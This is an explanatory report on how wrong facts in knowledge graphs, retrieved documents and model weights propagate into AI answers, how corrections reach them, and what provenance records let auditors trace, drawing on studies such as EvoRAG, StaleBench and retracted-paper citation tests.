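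For a count, the more likely problem is that the list includes the wrong people. If four of the 200 people aren't directors, the true count is 196, and the error is 2%. Directors missing from the list would lower the count and could hide the mistake. An error this small is acceptable to a reader who needs only a rough figure, but not to one who needs the names.

### One wrong fact, many wrong answers

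An average error rate gives every statement the same weight, but users don't ask about every statement equally often. Suppose a graph has 1,000 statements and ten are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If one of those ten is used to answer a fifth of all questions, that one error could make up to a fifth of the answers wrong.

Fu and colleagues point out that questions to a shared graph concentrate on ongoing events and popular topics, so a single outdated fact about one of these misleads many users. Everyone who searched for Altman's name could see his date of death, even though it was only one value in an enormous graph.

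A statement can also matter because many different questions depend on it. Few people ask which country Beirut is in, but a query for films by directors born in Lebanon may have to look up each director's city of birth and then that city's country. If someone changes Beirut's country in the graph, every director born there disappears from the results. A user who sees the shorter list has no reason to suspect that the error is in Beirut's entry.

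Errors in popular facts are more likely to be noticed because many people watch those facts. Volunteers reverted the first Altman edit in 42 minutes, and strangers reported the panel on social media. A wrong birthplace for a little-known painter misleads far fewer people per day but could remain for years. Over time it may mislead as many people as an error in a popular fact, and it is much less likely to be reported.

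All of this applies to passages of text too, since many users can read the same wrong article. But text tends to repeat important facts in many places, so a retrieval system may fetch a second passage that contradicts the first. A graph is designed to store each fact once, which makes it easier to maintain but also means that one bad edit can be enough to produce wrong answers.

### Does a wrong fact always change the answer?

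When an answer comes from running a query, a wrong fact affects it predictably. Suppose the graph has two entries for Alaouié's nationality, drawn from different passages, and one wrongly gives "Peruvian". The query returns both "Lebanese" and "Peruvian", so the user can see that something is wrong. If the wrong entry is the only one, the query returns just "Peruvian", with no second entry to reveal the error.

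A language model that reads the same statements may repeat the error, or it may ignore the graph because it learned during training that Alaouié was Lebanese. Researchers have found both outcomes in experiments with planted false facts. For example, misleading statements sharply reduced RoG's score, while scrambled relations barely affected an older system on science questions.

These experiments measure how sensitive a system is to errors, but they provide little evidence of how often errors cause wrong answers in everyday use. Most of them changed far more of the graph than ordinary mistakes would. Resistance to planted errors can also be a drawback. A model that ignores a false date of death because it learned in training that the person was alive will also ignore a correct date added after the person dies.

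The more closely an answer follows the graph, the easier it is to trace, but the more reliably it repeats the graph's errors. A system that follows the graph closely therefore needs good data more than one that can fall back on a model's memory.

### How many wrong answers come from outdated facts?

Fu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of a graph-retrieval system, which they call KRAG, by cause. KRAG collects everything within two steps of the entities in a question, selects the paths closest to the question in meaning, and gives them to a language model. On average over two sets of questions, the causes were:

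| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The answer needed a longer path than the system could follow | 20.7% |
| Irrelevant facts | 17.9% |
| Outdated information | 14.1% |
| Other, including facts missing from the graph and errors by the model | 47.3% |

These are shares of the wrong answers, not all answers. KRAG got 71% of the questions right on one set and 74% on the other, so outdated facts led to a wrong answer for roughly 4% of all questions. Poor retrieval caused more wrong answers than outdated facts did.

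The figures may not carry over to a graph like Wikidata, because an older language model, GPT-4o-mini, built these graphs from text and no volunteers maintained them. A curated graph might contain fewer outdated facts, or more if its editors can't keep up. In either kind of graph, missing facts may well cause more errors than outdated ones, but the study doesn't count the two separately.

EvoRAG, the system that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to reduce such errors by learning from feedback. After each answer, a language model grades it from 1 to 5 and estimates how much each path helped or misled. The system passes this estimate back to the individual statements in the path. Each statement has a running score, and the chance that the system retrieves it depends on a mixture:

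```
priority = (1 − α) × similarity to the question + α × running score
```

The weight α is also learned. A statement that keeps turning up behind bad answers gradually loses priority, while a useful one gains it.

The study compared this with older programs that look for suspicious statements by checking how well each fits the pattern of the rest. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

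| | RGB | MultiHop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAG, original graph | 71.0% | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| KRAG, graph refined with TransE | 67.7% | 50.1% | 27.7% |
| KRAG, graph refined with RotatE | 74.3% | 76.5% | 36.3% |
| EvoRAG | 84.0% | 80.3% | 48.2% |

TransE made results much worse on MultiHop, possibly because it treated unusual but true statements as errors, and a user may be asking about one of those statements.

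EvoRAG did well in its own tests, but the conditions were favourable. The model that graded the answers had the correct answers for comparison, which a live system usually wouldn't have. The practice questions also came from the same parts of the graph as the test questions. Fu and colleagues did this to imitate many users asking about the same topics, so the results don't show how well the method works on parts of the graph that few people ask about.

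The scores also measure usefulness rather than truth. Fu and colleagues say that feedback on answers isn't enough to verify or correct a fact. If enough people got bad answers about Bob's job, the statement that he works at Zelo would fall in the rankings, but it would stay in the graph, and a direct query would still return it.

EvoRAG can add its own errors. When a chain of statements proves useful, the system creates a shortcut between its two ends, and a language model names the new relation. If Eva's brother Bob works at Google, the shortcut might link Eva to Google. A badly chosen name could turn that link into a statement that Eva works there, which no source claimed.

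## How is a wrong fact corrected, and does the correction reach the answers?

Suppose a graph gives Borhane Alaouié's nationality as Peruvian, and an editor changes it to Lebanese. Anyone who then asks for the nationality of the director of *Kafr Kasem* gets the right answer, because the database looks up the value each time a query runs. The same edit corrects every later answer produced by running a query that uses the statement. But it doesn't correct the wrong answers people have already received, and other systems may still hold copies of the old value.

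### Finding the answers that used the wrong fact

If the system saved a derivation with each answer, it can search the derivations to find the affected answers. Every past answer with b, the variable for the nationality statement, in its polynomial depended at least partly on that statement. Setting b to 0 shows which of these answers have no other support. The system can then run those queries again.

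This search misses some wrong answers, though. Suppose people asked three questions before the correction:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Was b in the old derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the nationality of the director of *Kafr Kasem*? | Peruvian | Lebanese | Yes |
| Which films have a Peruvian director? | A list with *Kafr Kasem* | The same list without it | Yes |
| Which films have a Lebanese director? | A list without *Kafr Kasem* | The same list with it | No |

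The third answer was wrong because a statement was missing, and a derivation lists only the statements that a query used. To catch such cases, the system also has to keep the queries and rerun every one that asks about nationality. That takes more computing, and most of the answers will not have changed.

Many graphs also store statements that software has inferred from others by applying rules. If a rule had produced (Kafr Kasem, director's nationality, Peruvian), that statement would remain after the edit until something removed it. Applying every rule again can be slow on a large graph. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) instead describes a way to work out what a deletion could affect, for a rule language that handles facts that hold at particular times. The method lists the deleted facts, then keeps adding any fact that a rule derives using one already on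 the list, until there are no more to add. The paper proves that the list will include every inferred fact that should be removed. Some facts on the list may still be derivable in another way, so the software has to check before removing them.

Copies outside the database are harder to correct. An organisation can clear its own caches, but it can't recall a spreadsheet that someone has downloaded, and it usually has no record of who downloaded one. The false report of Sam Altman's death seems to have stayed in Google's panel after volunteers removed it from Wikipedia.

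### Removing a wrong answer can remove right ones

Often someone knows that an answer is wrong but doesn't know which stored fact is to blame. Database researchers call the task of removing an answer by deleting some of the data behind it "deletion propagation". The problem dates back to at least 1982, according to Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*

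Suppose a company's database has three rows about who can open which files:

1. Ann belongs to the group Finance.
2. Finance can open the file Budget.
3. Finance can open the file Payroll.

A query for the files each person can open returns (Ann, Budget) by combining rows 1 and 2, and (Ann, Payroll) by combining rows 1 and 3. If (Ann, Payroll) is wrong, deleting row 3 removes only that answer, but deleting row 1 also removes (Ann, Budget), which is correct.

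If a fourth row puts Ben in Finance, and Ben should have access to both files, no deletion removes only the wrong answer. Deleting row 3 would take Payroll away from Ben, and deleting row 1 would still take Budget away from Ann. The company would have to restructure the data, perhaps by giving Ben a separate group with access to Payroll. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) has an example of the same problem with users, groups and files.

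Even finding out whether a harmless deletion exists can be difficult. Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (2002), proved that this is NP-hard for queries like the one above, even with only two tables of two columns each. No known method is fast in every case as the data grows. If Ann belongs to 20 groups that can all open Payroll, removing her access means breaking all 20 connections, each by deleting either the membership or the permission. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, each of which may affect different colleagues. Most queries, however, join tables on unique identifiers, and Buneman and colleagues note that a fast method exists for those.

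Makhija and Gatterbauer express all the known versions of the problem as integer linear programs, a standard form of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Roughly, each unknown is 1 if a row is to be deleted and 0 if it is to be kept, and off-the-shelf software looks for the combination that does the least damage. The solving time depends heavily on the details of the formulation. In one experiment, a better formulation cut it from over three hours to under 20 seconds.

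The deletion that does the least damage may be the wrong correction. In the three-row example, deleting row 3 does the least damage. But if Ann has left Finance, row 1 is the false one, and her access to Budget is wrong as well. The software can suggest which rows to check, but someone still has to find out which is false.

### Overwriting a fact or marking it as superseded

An editor can correct a wrong fact by overwriting it or by keeping it and marking it as no longer valid. For example, if an editor overwrites "Bright House Field", the outdated name of the Phillies' spring training stadium, the graph holds only the current name and later answers are right. But nothing in the graph will then explain why the system used to give the old name, so the old answer will look made up to anyone who checks it later.

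Keeping the old statement with an end date avoids this, but it suits only facts that used to be true. An end date on Alaouié's Peruvian nationality would imply that he had once been Peruvian. Some databases therefore store two sets of dates, one for when a statement was true and one for when the database contained it. With both, an auditor can see that the graph listed him as Peruvian until March and that this was never correct. Wikidata editors can also mark a statement as wrong without deleting it, by giving it the deprecated rank.

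Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, warns against overwriting facts when the record has to show their history, as in audits or disputed claims about a person. Overwriting can also permanently erase a fact if software mistakes two different facts for versions of the same one.

Keeping old versions means that every query has to exclude them. An executed query can do this exactly, with a condition such as "has no end date", but only if whoever writes the query includes it and editors have entered the end dates. A similarity search has no such condition unless developers add one.

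### How often does a search return the old version?

StaleBench measures this problem in the memory of AI agents, which often store facts as short sentences and search them by similarity of meaning. In Murshed's example, an agent stores that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. When someone asks which team he rides for now, both sentences match the question about equally well.

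The benchmark contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, of which 468 were for the final tests. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them. Murshed then tried several remedies and had two language models answer from the top five results. These are some of the results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Old and current versions both in top five | Answer correct, no dates shown | Answer correct, dates shown |
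|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keep everything, move the newest match to the top | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Keep everything, match names in the question, newest first | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Overwrite old versions, match names in the question | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two methods returned the same top result for every question and differed only in the results below it. Yet without dates, the model's accuracy was 66 percentage points lower when old versions were among the results. For the other model, GLM-4.6, the gap was 29.5 points. A developer who checked only the top result would have thought the two methods were equally good.

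Qwen's low accuracy was partly due to the order of the sentences. When Murshed reversed the results in the second row, accuracy rose from 23 points below plain similarity search to 14 points above it. So the 32.9% probably reflects this model's sensitivity to order as much as the effect of outdated facts in general.

Showing the model the date of each sentence is the easiest remedy. It raised the score of plain similarity search from 55.8% to 95.9%, but it requires accurate dates and a system that passes them to the model. It also keeps the whole history, which took about twice as much storage (995 entries instead of 467).

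To overwrite a fact, a system must recognise that two sentences are about the same fact. A method that matched exact names ranked the current version first in 97.2% of cases when every sentence gave the full name, but in only 16.9% when later sentences used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Approximate matching raised this to 71.4%, and to 83.1% when the system also applied it to the question.

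Murshed also tested existing memory tools on 150 facts, and they failed in different ways. Graphiti, which stores facts in a graph, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. That search ranked the current fact first only 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the search used the marks. ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, has a language model edit nearby facts whenever a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6 making the edits, 98% of answers were correct. With Qwen, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new sentence didn't mention, and the results contained no version of 13% of the test facts.

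The benchmark covers facts that changed, like the stadium's name. Murshed left out corrections that declare an earlier statement false, so the results may not apply to cases like Alaouié's supposed Peruvian nationality. The benchmark's sentences also came from templates and are tidier than real notes.

In any graph-retrieval system, a correction can also fail at the last step if the model answers from what it learned in training instead of from the corrected statement it was given.

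### Retracted papers in AI answers

In a collection of documents, each copy of a wrong fact has to be corrected separately. If a newspaper corrects an article that called Alaouié Peruvian, a text-retrieval system has to fetch the page again before it can use the new version. Other articles that copied the claim stay as they were, and the system may cite one of those.

Retracted papers are a good test of whether corrections reach AI answers, because journals formally withdraw them and public databases record the retractions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues picked 15 such papers from the Retraction Watch database: the ten most cited of all retracted papers, and the five most recently retracted as of May 23, 2025. Between June and September 2025, they made five requests about each paper to the free versions of nine AI tools.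 They asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

| Tool | Papers with all five responses correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
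| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the last three tools, the ones made for research, may rely on databases that their makers don't regularly update, but couldn't confirm this.

The first column uses a strict standard, since one bad response out of five was enough to fail, and a vague answer such as "heavily criticized" counted as bad. The second column may be too generous, because leaving a paper out of an overview counted as correct even if the tool hadn't found the paper. All these versions are now old. With 15 papers, a difference of one or two between tools means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three research tools scoring zero.

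The information the tools needed was available in structured form in the database where the researchers found the papers. A tool could look up each paper's identifier before citing it, and Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such a check against Crossref or PubMed records. They don't think every tool should hide retracted papers, since a user may have good reasons to ask about one. A clear warning would be enough for a general chatbot.

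### Editing a model's weights

When an answer comes from a model's weights, there is no statement to edit. The developer can train the model further on corrected text, but this is a clumsy way to change one fact and may alter others. Model editing is meant to change a single fact by adjusting a small part of the weights.

*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) describes the main early methods. ROME (2022) grew out of experiments that traced which internal parts of GPT-2, a small early language model, mattered most when it recalled a fact. MEMIT (2023) builds on ROME and can make thousands of changes at once. MEND (2022) trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

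A successful edit has to carry over to other ways of asking the question and leave other facts unchanged. Researchers who check facts at random may miss damage to closely related ones. After changing Alaouié's nationality, for example, they would want to ask about other Lebanese directors.

The early benchmarks also used strange edits, such as moving Albert Einstein from physics to biology. Ammar Khodja and colleagues ask whether E = mc² would then be a result in biology too. They built a more realistic test by comparing Wikidata on January 4, 2021 with Wikidata on February 27, 2023, which gave them about 327,700 updates. Only 32,875 of these, or 10%, replaced one value with another, and that was the only kind of update the existing methods could make. Most of the others added information about an existing entity or introduced a new one, such as ChatGPT. (Some of the additions may be older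 facts that Wikidata had previously lacked.)

Even a simple replacement can affect other answers. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Juventus on the first of those two dates and for Al-Nassr on the second. The answer to "Which league does he play in?" also changed, but he was still a member of Portugal's national team. A query that looks up his club and then the club's league gives the new league as soon as someone updates the club. A model may have learned the league separately, so editing the club could leave the league unchanged.

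The 2025 experiments in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* suggest that models have difficulty working out the consequences of a new fact even when it is in the prompt and their weights are unedited. This is indirect evidence about model editing. ROME and the other early editing methods date from when models were much smaller, so their results are a poor guide to how well current models could be edited.

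### Complaints about false statements by chatbots

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. A company with a wrong date of birth in its customer database can change the entry and show the customer the result. A company's duty is much less clear when the error comes from a model's weights.

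A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. All of this was false, but the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the answer also gave the right number and sex of his children and the right home town. OpenAI later updated the model, but the Austrian privacy group noyb still filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 because it wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. noyb's case page shows that the Irish authority had taken the lead by June 2025. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland was still handling the complaint on October 14, 2026.

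An earlier complaint concerns a wrong date of birth. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, another case page, gives the sequence:

- **April 2024:** noyb files the complaint in Austria.
- **May 2024:** The Austrian authority attempts conciliation and says that, if this fails, it will send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment.
- **June 2024:** OpenAI replies to the person's request for access to their data, but noyb considers the reply incomplete.
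- **September 2024:** The Austrian authority decides that the case isn't its responsibility alone.
- **January 2025:** The Irish authority passes the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

The page still listed the case as pending in late 2025. In Poland, a 2023 complaint, *OpenAI GDPR Complaint LO*, sought access to personal data and its correction. The president of the Polish authority said in May 2025 that a decision on ChatGPT would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No ruling on any of these three complaints appears to be public yet.

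The law is also unsettled. Jansen asks whether a statement a model made up about a real person counts as personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If it isn't personal data, the duty to keep personal data accurate wouldn't apply.

Even if a regulator ordered a correction, outsiders would have trouble confirming that it had been made. A chatbot might stop repeating a false claim because its developer changed the weights, a filter now blocks the claim, or the chatbot now searches the web for the person's name. In the last two cases, the claim could return if someone used the same model without the filter or the search. Correction can also conflict with record-keeping, since an auditor may want the false statement kept and marked as wrong, while the person it concerns may want every copy deleted.

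### Comparing the four kinds of answer

The studies above each follow a correction through only one or two kinds of system, so this comparison rests partly on how the systems work:

| Kind of answer | Who can correct it | When it takes effect | How far it spreads | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed query | Anyone allowed to edit the database | At the next query, unless a cache or copy still has the old value | To all later answers that use the statement; to past ones only if someone finds and reruns them | Yes, with access to the data and the query |
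| Graph retrieval | Anyone allowed to edit the graph | At the next retrieval, with the same exception | Only to answers where the search finds the new statement and the model follows it | Partly, since the statement is visible but the model's use of it is not |
| Text retrieval | The publisher of each document, or the operator of the search index | When the system fetches the document again | One document at a time | Partly, since other documents may still repeat the error |
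| Weights | Whoever controls the model | After an edit or further training | Unpredictably, to other wordings and related facts | Only by asking many questions |

Executed queries are better in most respects, but their advantage depends on whether the person who finds an error can edit the database and check the result. A volunteer can do both in Wikidata within minutes. A customer who finds an error in a company's private database has to ask the company to fix it, much as Holmen had to ask OpenAI, and may have no way to see whether it did.

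Quick corrections are also risky, because a false edit takes effect just as fast as a true one. Database operators can require a second person to approve each change, which makes vandalism less likely but leaves real errors in place for longer. For dates of death, where a mistake is embarrassing and a few hours' delay does little harm, the extra check is probably worth it.

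## What can an auditor do with the records of structured retrieval?

Suppose a system told someone in February that the director of *Kafr Kasem* was Peruvian, an editor corrected the graph in March, and the person asks in November where the answer came from. The same query now returns "Lebanese". Without records from February, an auditor can't tell whether the graph was wrong, the query was wrong or a model made the answer up.

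### What to keep

| Record | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact words the user typed | The auditor can't judge whether the query fits. The user may have asked about the producer |
| Model version | The model that wrote the query, with its instructions and settings | Nobody can tell which other answers may have the same fault |
| Query text | Film to director, then director to nationality | A wrong query looks the same as a wrong fact |
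| Data snapshot | The graph as it stood in February | Running the query again gives "Lebanese", and "Peruvian" looks invented |
| Result | "Peruvian", as the database returned it | The error could have come from a model that rephrased the result |
| Derivation | The two statements the query combined | The auditor has to work out which statements to check |
| Source identifiers | The passage behind each statement | The auditor can't tell a wrong source from a misread one |
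| Uncited search steps | A second entry, "Lebanese", that the system fetched and ignored | Nobody learns that the system had contrary evidence |

An auditor who has the query and the snapshot can recompute the result and the derivation, but can't recompute the question or the snapshot from the other records. The result is still worth saving, because if it differs from the recomputed one, some other record is wrong. Records of uncited steps matter most in graph retrieval, where a model may depend on entities that it visited but didn't cite. For business data, the auditor also needs the version of the semantic layer that was in use at the time.

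### Running the query again

A saved query should return the same result on the same snapshot, with a few exceptions, such as a query that uses today's date. The school query returns only the top row, so its answer could also change if two schools tied for first on enrolment, because the database may list either one first.

The saved query text gives an auditor a much stronger test than running the model again. The model may write a different query for the same question, and its developer may have withdrawn the version from February.

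A successful rerun confirms that the database produced the answer, but not that the answer is right. The K-12 query, for example, returns the same wrong school every time.

A database can keep each version of a row with the dates when it was current, then rebuild the data as it stood at any given time. This avoids saving a full copy of the data with every answer, which would take far too much storage. It works only if editors don't overwrite the history.

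### A shared vocabulary

Organisations record all this in different ways, which makes it hard for an outsider's software to read the records. The W3C's PROV standard supplies common terms for three kinds of thing: entities, such as a query or a passage; activities, such as running the query; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. It also names the links between them. For the February answer, part of the record might look like this:

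```
answer       wasGeneratedBy      query run
query run    used                query text
query run    used                February snapshot
query text   wasGeneratedBy      model run
model run    used                question
model run    wasAssociatedWith   model version
statement b  wasDerivedFrom      passage 7
```

PROV standardises the links, but developers decide how much to record, so a valid PROV record could leave out the snapshot. Simple links from an answer to its statements also don't show how the query combined those statements, so the system has to store the polynomial too.

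*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) gives a made-up example about a company's budget. A controller's comment explains that spending was 1.84 million off plan because contractors became employees sooner than expected. A PROV "wasDerivedFrom" link leads to page 4 of a memo, and the record gives the explanation a confidence of 0.82 and the status "ExpertConfirmed". But the expert who confirmed the explanation is the same controller, and an auditor who reads only the status would assume that someone else had checked it.

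### Citing data that changes

A reader outside the organisation needs a way to refer to the February result. "Wikidata, 2026" is too vague, because the graph changes all the time. Silvello points out that people often need to cite a query and its result over a source with several versions.

Silvello refers to recommendations on this problem from the Research Data Alliance, an organisation that promotes data sharing. Under these, a database keeps dated versions of its data, stores each cited query with the time it ran, and gives the query a permanent identifier. It also saves a checksum, a short code computed from the result that almost certainly changes if the result does. A reader who follows the identifier can run the query on both the old data and the current data. In the example, they would get "Peruvian" and "Lebanese", and know that the graph had changed.

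Citations let readers check a claim, but they also credit the people who collected the data, and Silvello argues that research on language models has largely neglected this second purpose. It isn't obvious how to divide the credit. With the polynomial a·b + a·c, an equal split among the three entries gives each a third. Splitting the credit equally between the two derivations, and then between the entries in each, gives a half to a and a quarter each to b and c. The calculation is even harder when entries come from shared sources.

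Silvello knows of no system based on a language model that cites only the rows it used, possibly because training text contains few proper data citations, so models rarely learn to write them. Silvello expects citing data at query time to be the easiest part of the problem, since the system still has access to the source.

Silvello also cites a 2025 study in which people trusted answers with citations too much, even when the citations were random.

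### A complete chain to the wrong source

Lunyakin tested a graph-retrieval system on 145 questions about company filings. It starts from the company, financial term and year in the question and follows links to pages of evidence. It saves every link that it considered, with the reason for accepting or rejecting it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then writes the answer. The comparison included ordinary keyword search and a simpler graph without an ontology:

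| | Keyword search | Simpler graph | Graph with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Citation score (0 to 1) | 0.463 | 0.488 | 0.515 |
| Evidence from the wrong company | 16.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence from the wrong period | 23.0% | 28.2% | 20.5% |

The graph didn't make the answers more accurate. The automatic scoring was very strict, and another model that reviewed 30 answers per system judged 23% to 30% correct. The citation score measures how closely the cited evidence matches the evidence that the benchmark lists. The ontology-based system beat keyword search on 23 questions, lost on 4 and tied on 118, so the improvement is probably real but small. The third row contains zeros because a rule prevents the search from crossing from one company to another. Lunyakin acknowledges that keyword search could use a company filter too.

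An auditor can use the saved steps to explain retrieval mistakes. For a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, keyword search ranked a page from a Nike filing first. The ontology-based system ranked the right Amazon page first but also included two pieces of evidence from 2017. Its records show that this happened because the system required evidence to match the company but used the year only for ranking. Both systems answered correctly, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed either problem.

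An audit during development found a more serious fault. Several pieces of evidence shared a link in the graph that could hold only one citation, so each new piece could overwrite the citation of an earlier one.

Suppose page 3 of a film encyclopedia has one sentence about Alaouié's nationality and another about his date of birth, but the graph has only one link from the book to that page. Software saves the nationality sentence as the link's citation, then overwrites it with the sentence about his birth. An auditor who traces "Lebanese" can follow an unbroken chain to the right book and page, but will find the wrong sentence cited.

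Lunyakin found the fault because the audit compared each saved identifier with the evidence it was supposed to identify and counted the mismatches. If the audit had checked only whether each chain reached a source, all of them would have passed. After the repair, all 426 pieces of evidence had the right identifier.

The records still have gaps. If a piece of evidence reaches the final ranking but isn't selected, the system doesn't save the reason. The path check confirms only that the system saved a path for each piece of evidence, and doesn't retrace that path through the graph. The records also end when the model starts reading the evidence, so they can't show how the model used it. Lunyakin hasn't tested whether the records help people check answers faster or catch more errors.

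### When several agents contribute to one report

*Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG* (Slany, Amling and colleagues) addresses that last problem for financial audits. In the system it describes, one agent predicts a company's yearly return from economic indicators, and another does the same for the company's sector. Both store their predictions in a graph, along with how much each indicator mattered. A language model then compares the two predictions. An auditor can inspect each prediction but can't see how much it influenced the model's final text.

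To estimate how much each agent's results affect the text, the researchers hide one agent's part of the graph at a time and score how much the text changes, as XGRAG does. They tried this on 100 companies, using public stock-market data instead of real audits. Hiding a relevant agent's results changed the text, but the scores for the separate agents didn't add up to the score for hiding everything, so an auditor can't read them as percentage shares.

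An example in the paper shows another weakness. The model has to summarise Ina Marie's publications on financial audits from her name, one publication and the subject area. Hiding the publication scores 0.40, but hiding her name scores only 0.05, even though the summary then no longer mentions her. In a real audit, a missing company name could matter far more than a large change in wording.

### Checking a model's claims against a graph

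An auditor can also use a graph to test answers that came from somewhere else, including a model's weights. This usually takes four steps:

1. Software turns a sentence into a statement, such as (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese).
2. It finds the graph's identifiers for the person and the country.
3. It searches for a matching statement, or for a path that connects the two.
4. It decides whether what it found supports the claim.

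*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) applies this to facts from GPT-4.1 on subjects such as Jane Austen and World War II, and runs SPARQL queries on Wikidata to look for each relation. An error in any step can make a correct claim look wrong. If the second step picks someone else with the same name, for example, the query will search the wrong person's entry.

Medical claims often have no exact match in a knowledge graph, so *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores them by the paths that connect their concepts. GPT-4o extracts the claims, and a medical dictionary matches different names for the same concept, such as "haemoptysis" and "Hemoptysis". The paper's system, FAITH, then finds the shortest path between a claim's two concepts in a graph with 23 million relationships. A claim scores higher if the path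 is short, avoids very general concepts and has relations similar to the one in the claim.

FAITH gave different scores to the answers of five models that several older measures rated about the same. Its scores also agreed better with clinicians' judgments than the alternatives. It is therefore useful for comparing models, but its score for a single claim calls for more caution. A drug can have a path to a disease because it treats the disease or because it is dangerous for people who have it. FAITH is meant to separate these cases by comparing the meanings of the relations numerically, but such methods can rate opposites as similar because they occur in similar contexts.

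FAITH also excludes claims whose terms it can't find. An answer with one correct claim and nine about invented drugs could therefore get a good score from the correct claim alone. An auditor would need to see how many claims FAITH left out.

### Checking a chain of reasoning

The same approach works on the steps a model writes before its answer. In an early study, *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) matched each step to the most similar statement in Freebase, a large public graph. They counted a step as a factual error if the similarity was below 0.7. They then checked that each step started where the previous one ended and that the last step reached the right answer.

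The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 50 for its answers and 37 for its reasoning on one set of questions, and 24 and 4 on a harder set. Across six models, the gap between answer and reasoning scores averaged about 16 points on each set. All six models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

The gap also overstates how often the reasoning was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues assumed the graph was complete, so the software could reject a true step that was missing from Freebase. When two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses, they agreed with 95% of the chains the software had approved, but the software had rejected 16% of the chains they considered sound. Even an approved chain may not show how the model reached its answer.

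### A missing statement doesn't refute a claim

If a model's answer gives Beirut as Alaouié's birthplace and the graph has no birthplace for him, the answer may still be true. A fact-checker therefore needs at least three verdicts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses a model to classify each statement as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or undetermined. Statements with conflicting evidence also count as undetermined.

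A value in the graph that differs from the model's answer doesn't always contradict it. A person has only one date of birth, so if the model and the graph give different dates, at least one must be wrong. But someone can have two nationalities, so "Lebanese" in the graph doesn't rule out "Peruvian" in the answer. Checking an answer therefore requires knowing which relations allow several values.

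*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) criticises methods that write a query assuming the graph already contains the answer. Its system starts from the entities in the claim, explores the statements around them, and keeps searching if the evidence is insufficient. If the graph can't settle the claim, a second source may help, but only if it's independent. Models are trained on Wikipedia and many graphs import facts from it, so a model and a graph can agree because both contain the same Wikipedia error.

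The same confusion between "missing" and "wrong" affects checks on queries. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested whether an ontology could find errors in the SPARQL queries that language models write. In a made-up example, the ontology has a rule that cities can't have birth dates. If someone asks when Dublin was founded and the query looks up its birth date, the check flags the error. But if someone asks who founded Dublin and the query returns everyone born there, the check finds nothing wrong, because people can be born in cities.

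They had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer 210 questions about proteins three times each:

| Check | Wrong answers it flagged | Correct answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology published with the database | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Checking answers against the published ontology was hardly better than flagging them at random. In a sample of correct answers that the check flagged, two annotators agreed on the cause of the false alarm in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the query used a term that the ontology didn't define, and in the other 11 the check treated missing data as a violation.

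These checks never compare the query with the question. When the researchers changed the meaning of correct queries, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum, neither ontology in the table caught any of the 245 changes. A language model given the question caught all 41 it judged. It also caught more errors than either ontology on real answers. But when the agents revised their answers in response, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

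### What the records can't show

An auditor can see in the log that the model wrongly queried the film's country, but not why. The model may have misread the question or copied a pattern from training. The auditor can reword the question and see when the mistake returns, which gives some evidence of how the model tends to behave but not of what happened in the original case. The auditor can also ask the model for its reasons, but would need to check that explanation too.

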